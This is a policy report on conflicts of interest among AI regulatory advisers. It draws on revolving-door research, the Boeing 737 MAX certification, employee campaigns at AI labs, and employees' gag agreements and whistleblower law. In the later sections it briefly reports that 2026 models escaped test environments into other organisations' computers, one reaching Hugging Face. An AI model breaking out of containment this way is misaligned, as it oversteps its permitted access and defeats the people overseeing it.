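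SEC lawyers and patent examiners impress future employers in different ways. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how the SEC wins, and having won a large judgment against another firm's client is good evidence of that. A patent firm wants its applications granted. Nobody argues the other side before the examiner, and supervisors approve most of junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny, so an examiner can please the firm by being lenient at little risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) also describes research findings that differ by agency.

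AI regulation involves both sorts of work. A government tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards shows a skill that every developer wants, so testers have good reason to look hard. An official who decides in private whether a company may release a model is more like the patent examiner. If the comparison holds, governments should worry more about the people who make decisions based on the test results than about testers who hope to join a company later.

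### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

Aviation goes further than the cases so far, in which the officials worked for the government or the advisers sat on a public committee. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise an aircraft maker's employees to check, on the agency's behalf, that a design meets safety rules. The company pays and manages them. The FAA has delegated checks this way for decades because it has never had enough engineers to do them all itself.

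The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee wrote the main congressional report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It blames production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a "culture of concealment", among other things, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). It also blames "conflicted representation", meaning that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still answered to Boeing.

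Boeing had a financial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. The FAA might have required that training if it had seen MCAS as a new system that could move the controls by itself. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed.

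The FAA also did not learn that a test pilot in a Boeing simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result and did not pass it on. Some of the FAA officials responsible for the plane also did not know that Boeing had later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Because Boeing designed and tested MCAS, the FAA had no independent way to notice that this information was missing.

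More expertise inside the FAA would have helped only in part. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists on safety questions after Boeing objected. The investigators also faulted the agency for "numerous oversight lapses and accountability gaps", as quoted in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

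- The FAA must approve each company employee who acts for it, and must assign its own specialists to advise them.
- Company supervisors may not interfere with these employees' work for the FAA.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate some decisions about new or critical design features until it has checked the assumptions behind them, such as how fast a pilot will react.

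The case shows how delegation can fail. Employees who worked for both the company and the regulator had information the regulator needed, and it stayed inside the company. One disaster can't show how often delegation fails, though, and commercial flying became very safe while the FAA relied on it.

### What carries over to AI

Some of these lessons should apply to AI fairly directly:

- An adviser tied to a single company is a bigger concern than one with ties to several competitors. Most staff at frontier developers have the first kind of tie, since their pay and shares come from one employer.
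- A company can carry out a safety test properly and still mislead, through its choice of what to test or how it words the conclusion. A government that checks only the method will miss this.
- Company staff who do official work need a protected way to report to the regulator, and the regulator needs the right to see results that nobody has offered it.

The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over, for several reasons.

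- There are only a few frontier developers. A patent examiner can choose among many law firms, and an SEC lawyer usually joins a firm that defends companies rather than a company the lawyer has sued. An AI official who wants to keep working on the most capable models has a handful of possible employers, and may regulate all of them. With so few companies, researchers will also struggle to run a study like the one on patents.
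- The equity stakes are far larger. The FDA let one committee member take part in a January 2025 meeting despite owning $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing companies, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. The FDA reasoned that this was under 5% of the member's investments other than property. An AI engineer with $1 million of vested shares has at least 20 times as much at stake, often in a single company.
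- Medicine has more experts to choose from. For 17 meetings of the FDA's opioid committees, the agency issued 496 invitations, excluded members for conflicts or accepted their withdrawal 15 times, and needed only that one financial waiver. Its cancer drug committee needed 24 waivers over a similar period, so even medicine has specialties where untied experts are harder to find. For a question about an unreleased AI model, there may be none.
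- AI changes fast. The drug, patent and SEC studies each cover about 15 years or more of decisions under fairly stable rules. In AI, the companies, their products and the rules may all have changed before anyone has collected enough decisions to study. The boom also pulls people out of government. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators left for the private sector more often in good times, and that the best educated left soonest.
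- There is little settled science. Drug committees judge clinical trials by methods that researchers have spent decades refining, and Lundh and colleagues could still find a bias that the standard checks missed. AI has no comparable agreement on what counts as a good safety test, so a biased adviser has more room to defend a convenient answer and an honest one is more likely to be wrong.

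## Do safety researchers at AI companies advise against their employers' interests?

Safety researchers at frontier developers study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, so an official who is worried about a new model has good reason to ask them. Many of them also own equity in a company that strict rules could cost a lot of money. The argument for distrusting their advice goes roughly like this:

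- Pay and equity tie researchers to the company's value.
- Companies hire people who share their outlook, and working there strengthens it.
- Employees who disagree leave or keep quiet.
- So the people still inside will tend to recommend what suits the company.

A researcher could sincerely believe their advice and still hold those beliefs partly because of where they work.

### Does the money make them loyal?

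*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI are also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026), so bad publicity now could cost staff with equity an unusually large amount.

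But these researchers are rich because their skills are scarce, which also makes them hard to replace. If every competitor wants to hire them, they can criticise their employer without much fear for their careers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. High pay therefore gives researchers more reason to care about the company's value but less reason to fear losing their jobs, and we can't tell from the pay alone which effect is larger.

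### Do company experts think differently?

If companies hire people who already share their views, or influence the views of those they hire, their experts should hold different views from experts elsewhere. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports such a difference in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of AI experts. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the company experts were not just more trusting in general.

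A larger survey had more mixed results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, in mid-2024. Those in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. However, 43% of industry researchers, close to the 47% of academics, thought AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their text or images, a rule that would be very expensive for the companies. Researchers in firms were also more likely than others to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%).

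In the survey's best-known result, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, as their main worry. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act as people intend. These figures are only weak evidence that safety researchers who warn of extinction are out of step with their field, because each person could name just one main worry, and even the most common answer, malicious use, got only 11%. Somebody who thinks extinction is quite possible might still worry more about criminals using AI next year. O'Donovan and colleagues don't break this answer down by employer, and 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

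*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the only one of the three surveys that separates safety researchers from other respondents. In it, 111 experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows some of the average ratings beside the percentages from the other two surveys.

| View | Universities | Companies | Safety researchers |
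|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (McClain and colleagues) | 60% | 39% | Not separated |
| AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 47% | 43% | Not separated |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (Field, 1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field, 1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
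| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time (Field, 1 to 5) | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

On the two statements about catastrophic risks, the safety researchers in Field's survey differ from the university and company groups much more than those groups differ from each other. On whether safety work wastes time, they fall between the two. But the averages suggest that only seven safety researchers and 14 people at companies answered these questions (every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths). With samples this small, the gap between universities and companies could easily be due to chance. Most of the safety researchers also came to the survey through a fellowship in Cambridge, so their answers are weak evidence of what safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic think.

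None of these surveys isolates safety researchers at AI companies. "Private companies" covers far more than frontier developers, and a gap between employers could mean that companies change people's minds or that people choose companies they already trust. Telling an official that your own company should delay its next product could also be far riskier than giving an opinion about AI in general in a survey, and no survey has recorded what researchers say in that position.

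### Do dissenters leave or keep quiet?

Some safety researchers do leave. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly resigned in July 2026 over the company's contract with the Pentagon, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, a case discussed in more detail below.

People who keep quiet are harder to count, but there are some hints. In July 2026 employees of several frontier developers published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list of signers made on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries. Of these, 267, almost a quarter, are anonymous, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the petition. The anonymous signers may have feared strangers online more than their managers. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive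 information. Curi reads the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate, but OpenAI's stated reason was a breach of trust. Contracts may also restrict what staff can say.

Some dissenters speak publicly without resigning. The day after Coxon announced his resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to Curi, several other Anthropic employees also endorsed Coxon's concerns.

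### The case for trusting them

Many safety researchers took their jobs because they were worried about AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought its AI development had become reckless, according to Mission Local. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July petition said they had dedicated their career to safety because highly capable AI could go very well or very badly for humanity. Equity gives researchers like this a financial incentive that conflicts with their reason for taking the job.

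This is a good reason to doubt that safety researchers will hide risks to protect the share price. But people who have built a career on a danger may overrate it, and their status depends on others taking it seriously. Officials should allow for that too.

Safety researchers may also be biased about what to do. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers inside the companies can see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. This belief may be correct, but it is convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job at a frontier developer. So a safety researcher could be frank about how dangerous AI is but much less reliable on whether their own company should stop.

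### What one piece of advice can reveal

Advice that suits the employer is weak evidence of bias, because an honest adviser will often give it too. Advice against the employer's interests is much stronger evidence that the adviser is honest.

Suppose an official thinks an adviser is equally likely to be honest or to be loyal to the company. An honest adviser would support 60% of proposals, whether or not they help the company. A loyal adviser would support 90% of proposals that help the company and 10% of those that hurt it.

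If the adviser supports a proposal that helps the company, the probability that they are loyal to the company rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If they support one that hurts the company, it falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%. The official learns far more in the second case, so in judging employee campaigns we should look for ones that asked for something the employer didn't want.

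### Campaigns against the employer

In one of several employee campaigns, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in September 2024 supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed the bill, according to Mission Local, so the letter is good evidence that the OpenAI staff who signed it were not simply following their employer. The evidence is weaker for the other signers, because some had already left their companies and others worked for companies with different positions on the bill.

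In 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter about military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signers wanted both companies to refuse it too, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They were asking their employers to turn down business and side with a competitor. But the letter was about the ethics of military use, and people who oppose their employer on that may not do so on a technical question about its models.

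Some employees have also spent their own money supporting candidates who favour tighter safety rules. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to one group that backs them, Guardrails Alliance. It is a super PAC, a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and it exists partly to counter Leading the Future, a network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future spent $6 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had championed a state AI safety law. Mission Local found that 16 OpenAI employees together gave Bores $86,000.

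These donors were opposing their president, which is not quite the same as opposing their employer. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI says it has not donated to any super PAC. However, Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was consulted when the PAC was being set up.

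Donations from Anthropic's staff were larger but are less informative. Five employees gave $2.2 million to Public First, another committee that backs AI safety rules, and Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million. Because he and the employees backed the same side, their donations could reflect shared beliefs or the company's interests.

The OpenAI campaigns seem to have had some effect. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, credits pressure from staff. Employees also told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. A spokesperson attributed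 the company's positions to how quickly the technology was advancing, and Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash.

If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff and management now agree on more than they did partly because the staff persuaded management. This complicates the argument for distrusting the staff's advice. An official who looked only at current positions might wrongly conclude that the company had shaped the staff's views.

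The people in these campaigns all chose to act in public. OpenAI has more than 10,000 employees, judging by LinkedIn, and 16 of them gave money to Bores. We don't know what the others think, or what any of them say in private meetings with officials.

### A petition that the companies liked

Pacing the Frontier is the largest of the 2026 campaigns and probably the least useful for judging whether safety researchers are independent of their employers. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

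OpenAI and Anthropic had already called for something similar in June, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The signers included senior executives as well as researchers, and they did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). So signing put employees in little conflict with their employers and would not hurt the companies in the short term.

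Support varied a lot between companies. According to a count quoted by thezvi, which took employee numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic may attract more people who worry about AI, make its staff more worried, or make it easier for them to say so.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the petition was far too soft. He objected, for example, to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because it assumes that AI is basically good and needs some extra care. thezvi agrees that the wording is soft but thinks it had to be, since a blunter petition would have attracted fewer signers. Officials who read only the petition would get a milder view than some of its signers hold. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for instance, wrote separately that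 "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on safety. On 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". MPR News reported that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

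He gave up his Anthropic equity to do this. Staff have to stay for six months before any equity vests, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. He still owns equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and both companies are about to sell shares. But he is unlikely to be criticizing Anthropic to help OpenAI, because he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness.

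The sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that some commentators doubted his claims. His allegations were also narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate. An official could learn from him how people inside see the race, but he reported no specific misconduct to investigate.

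Coxon had also signed Pacing the Frontier six weeks earlier, while still at Anthropic. It was a careful request, and the company endorsed it. Once he had decided to leave, he accused Anthropic of irresponsibility. He may have held back while he worked there. He may also have changed his mind over the summer, when both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Hubinger's public agreement shows that at least a senior researcher at Anthropic could say something almost as blunt and keep the job.

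### When safety advice also makes money

Critics of AI companies also argue that safety warnings are good for business. If so, a researcher who calls for strict rules might still be serving their employer's interests.

One version of the argument is that rules burden smaller rivals more than large developers. Suppose a law requires safety audits that cost $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, and 20% for a startup that takes in $50 million. The large developer might welcome the law even if the audits were useless.

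Anthropic's position on distillation shows how hard it can be to separate safety motives from commercial ones. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In 2026 Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", according to the programmer and blogger Willison. Amodei warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the United States and that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A crackdown would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitations of its products. Anthropic denies having ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A researcher there who supported the crackdown could be worried about biological weapons, market share or both.

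The other version of this argument is that warnings advertise the product. When Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", he made them sound impressive as well as frightening. This explanation fits his warning better than it fits Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, because customers may want a very powerful model but don't want one that its developer can't control. Looking dangerous now also hurts AI companies' business, as the US government's restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT 5.6 showed.

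A company and a worried researcher can also want the same rule for different reasons. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. If both race, each gets a payoff of 2. If both slow down, each gets 3, because they avoid a disaster. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to this kind of game. A binding rule that slowed both developers would raise each payoff to 3, so a developer that cared only about its own payoff would support it, as would a researcher who cared only about preventing a disaster.

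When a safety researcher and their employer support the same rule, their agreement doesn't show whether the researcher is biased. It also doesn't make the rule bad, since the public might gain from it even if some supporters want it for selfish reasons.

### How to separate the explanations

An official could look for cases where sincere concern and commercial interest lead to different advice:

- **Rules that hit the employer hardest.** A company that wants to burden its rivals should oppose exempting small developers from an audit law. A researcher who is mainly worried about the most capable models should have little objection to the exemption. An official could also ask whether the researcher's own company should delay its next model if nobody else does, although a sincere researcher might say no for fear of helping a less careful competitor.
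- **Lobbying on the same bill.** A New York Assembly member complained in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) of a "long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. If a company's researchers call for a rule and its lobbyists oppose it, the researchers are probably not speaking for the company. The company's own warnings, though, deserve less trust.
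- **Changes in what the adviser owns.** If researchers' advice tends to change after they sell their equity or move to a competitor, money or loyalty may have been affecting it. One person's change of mind, like Coxon's, could have many other causes, so this would take records of advice from many people.
- **Statements with legal consequences.** Before a US company sells shares to the public, it files a document called an S-1 that describes its business and risks. Azeem Azhar, an investor and researcher, argued after Coxon's resignation that Anthropic should list the risk of human extinction there if it really believes in it. Leaving the risk out would look bad. Including it would prove less than Azhar suggests, because companies list all sorts of remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

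## Agreements that limit what former staff can tell governments

Former employees of frontier developers look like ideal government advisers. They have the practical skill and some inside knowledge, and their old managers can no longer fire them. But many have signed contracts that restrict what they can say, in some cases for life. The two main kinds forbid different things:

| | Non-disparagement agreement | Confidentiality agreement |
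|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Criticising the company, even truthfully and from public information | Revealing non-public information, even to praise the company |
| A remark that would break it | "They rush their safety tests" | "Their next model finished training in May" |
| How long it lasts | As long as the contract says; for life at OpenAI until 2024 and in some Google DeepMind contracts | Often indefinitely for trade secrets, sometimes a fixed number of years for the rest |
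| What breaking it can cost | Damages, or any pay or equity the company made conditional on silence | Dismissal for current staff; a lawsuit for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets |

### OpenAI's exit terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with both kinds of restriction. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, had seen it, and Willison (2024) quotes her account of the terms. Signers could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

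People who resign normally keep their vested equity, but under OpenAI's terms an engineer with $1 million of it could be sure of keeping it only by promising never to criticise the company. The agreement also banned people who signed it from mentioning it, so an official who heard only good things from a former employee could not find out whether that person was free to say anything else.

When Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left the company in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement limiting what he could say. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

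Vox published the terms on 17 May. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality" (Vox, 2024). The next day Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it, in a message quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then found his signature on documents that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely.

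On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also said it was releasing most of them from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A participant in *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that outsiders could not check how many people the company had released, because anyone still bound could not say so. The release did not cover confidentiality terms.

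In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. The signers asked companies to:

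- drop any agreement that bans criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The Washington Post reported in July that whistleblowers had also complained to the SEC, the financial markets regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to SEC rewards for tips and required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make disclosures the law allows.

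### Other developers, and OpenAI since then

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with the company's mission. Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June, he wrote, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic made a similar promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The promise is useful, but a company can change its policy more easily than a signed contract.

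The issue became public at Google DeepMind only in autumn 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left in October over Google's military work, told the BBC that she had decided to disregard a lifelong ban on criticising the company, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). British colleagues then found similar clauses in their own contracts. Google has said it doesn't plan to enforce the clause after people leave, as The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports. New hires no longer have to accept the clause, but existing contracts haven't changed, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

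Some staff wonder why Google would keep a clause it doesn't intend to use. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that if the company can't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google may have a more ordinary reason, such as not wanting to amend a lot of contracts, but it could release everybody from the clause with one letter, much as OpenAI did for most of its former staff.

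OpenAI's main dispute in 2026 has been about confidentiality. On 1 October it fired three researchers accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). At least some of the information was reportedly about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

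Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who withheld judgment on the firings but explained why the law probably wouldn't protect the researchers. California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press.

### Laws that override the contracts

A company can't use a contract to block every conversation with a government. Several laws override such contracts, but each covers only certain subjects, speakers and listeners.

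The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal law from 2016, protects people who reveal a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer. Under the U.S. Code, they must do so in confidence and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts. A court first granted it in 2018, to a fired manager whose former employer accused her of improperly giving its secrets to her lawyer, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. The immunity applies to trade secret claims and doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract, though courts are often unwilling to enforce a contract that would conceal lawbreaking.

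SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule (National Law Review, *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority*, 2024). In the first case under the rule, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a page by the whistleblower's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. The SEC has also acted against an employer that gave separation pay only to staff who declared that they had not filed a complaint with any federal agency (Mondaq, *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart*). If the whistleblowers described OpenAI's agreements correctly, those agreements probably broke this rule.

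Some lawyers question whether the SEC had the authority to adopt the rule. For AI, the rule's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. A former employee could use it to report that a developer had misled investors about safety, but not to report that a model was dangerous.

*California SB 53* (2025), a state law for frontier developers, took effect in January 2026. It bars a developer from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the developer may not retaliate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

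These protections have several gaps:

- **A high threshold.** A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The AI must also cause it in one of three ways: by giving expert help with certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.
- **An unclear group of people.** Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That could mean a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI.
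- **No contractors.** Legislators removed them from the bill, as a California Assembly analysis records, although developers often use contractors to test models.
- **Doubt about former staff.** The definition says "employee" and doesn't mention people who have left. A court might still refuse to let a company enforce an old contract against them.
- **Small fines.** The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, about a two-hundredth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Employees can also sue for damages.

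SB 53 helps other employees indirectly. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to report serious incidents. California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who report lawbreaking to the government, so it now protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider range of people, including former staff, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the EU AI Office runs a channel for reports. Employees can't sign away these rights, and a report does not violate a confidentiality agreement if the person reasonably believed it was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example if the authorities fail to act or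 the danger is imminent. But it covers only breaches of EU law, and it is unclear how much it would help someone in San Francisco whose contract and employer are American.

British whistleblowing law covers reports of lawbreaking and of danger to anyone's health or safety, and it cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected report. Protection depends partly on who receives the report.

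The United States has no comparable federal law for AI company staff, though Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed one. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no 50-person threshold. It would cover current and former employees, according to a press release from Grassley's office (*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double back pay (Legisletter, *S. 1792*).

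The bill went to a committee in May 2025 and had not moved by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They advocate for such laws, and Koch's group helps AI whistleblowers, as he explains in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

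### Four conversations with an official

Suppose a safety researcher has left a frontier developer in California after signing non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements. The researcher can safely talk to the government about some subjects but not others.

**(a) A broken law.** The researcher tells the attorney general that the company failed to report a critical safety incident within the 15 days SB 53 allows. The law protects the researcher most strongly in this case, even though both agreements might seem to forbid the report. California's whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act shields the researcher from liability for any trade secrets revealed in confidence to make the report. The main doubt is whether the California laws prohibit retaliation after someone has left, such as a bad reference, because they mostly cover how employers treat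 employees.

The law may not protect an employee who warns the government about a serious danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They think it is unclear whether an employee who had seen the danger coming and warned the government would have been protected. SB 53 would apply only if the person counted as a covered employee and had reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe on the scale it defines. A danger that might kill 40 people would not qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law can cover a serious danger to one person.

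The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for reporting a suspected violation of law, so even a report that SB 53 protects might not qualify. The company could not enforce the confidentiality agreement, but it might still sue the researcher over trade secrets. The researcher would then have to argue that the lawsuit was illegal retaliation, and it is hard to predict who would win.

**(c) A general opinion of the safety culture.** The researcher tells an official that managers overrule the safety team whenever a launch is close. A remark this general may not reveal anything confidential, although specific examples probably would. The main obstacle is the non-disparagement agreement. Whistleblower law is unlikely to protect the researcher, because they are reporting neither a violation nor a specific danger.

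Whether former staff can give officials their opinion depends mostly on their contract. Someone whom OpenAI released in 2024 can do so freely. Someone with an old DeepMind contract has to rely on Google's statement that it won't enforce the clause. It is unsettled whether a court would punish a private remark to an official. A legislature could avoid the problem by issuing a subpoena, since a private contract doesn't normally excuse a witness from answering.

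**(d) An unreleased training method.** A government adviser asks how the company trained its next model, and the researcher explains. Confidentiality agreements are meant to prevent this kind of disclosure. The method is probably a trade secret, and no whistleblower law applies unless the method is illegal or dangerous enough to qualify. The company could sue for breach of contract and for misuse of a trade secret.

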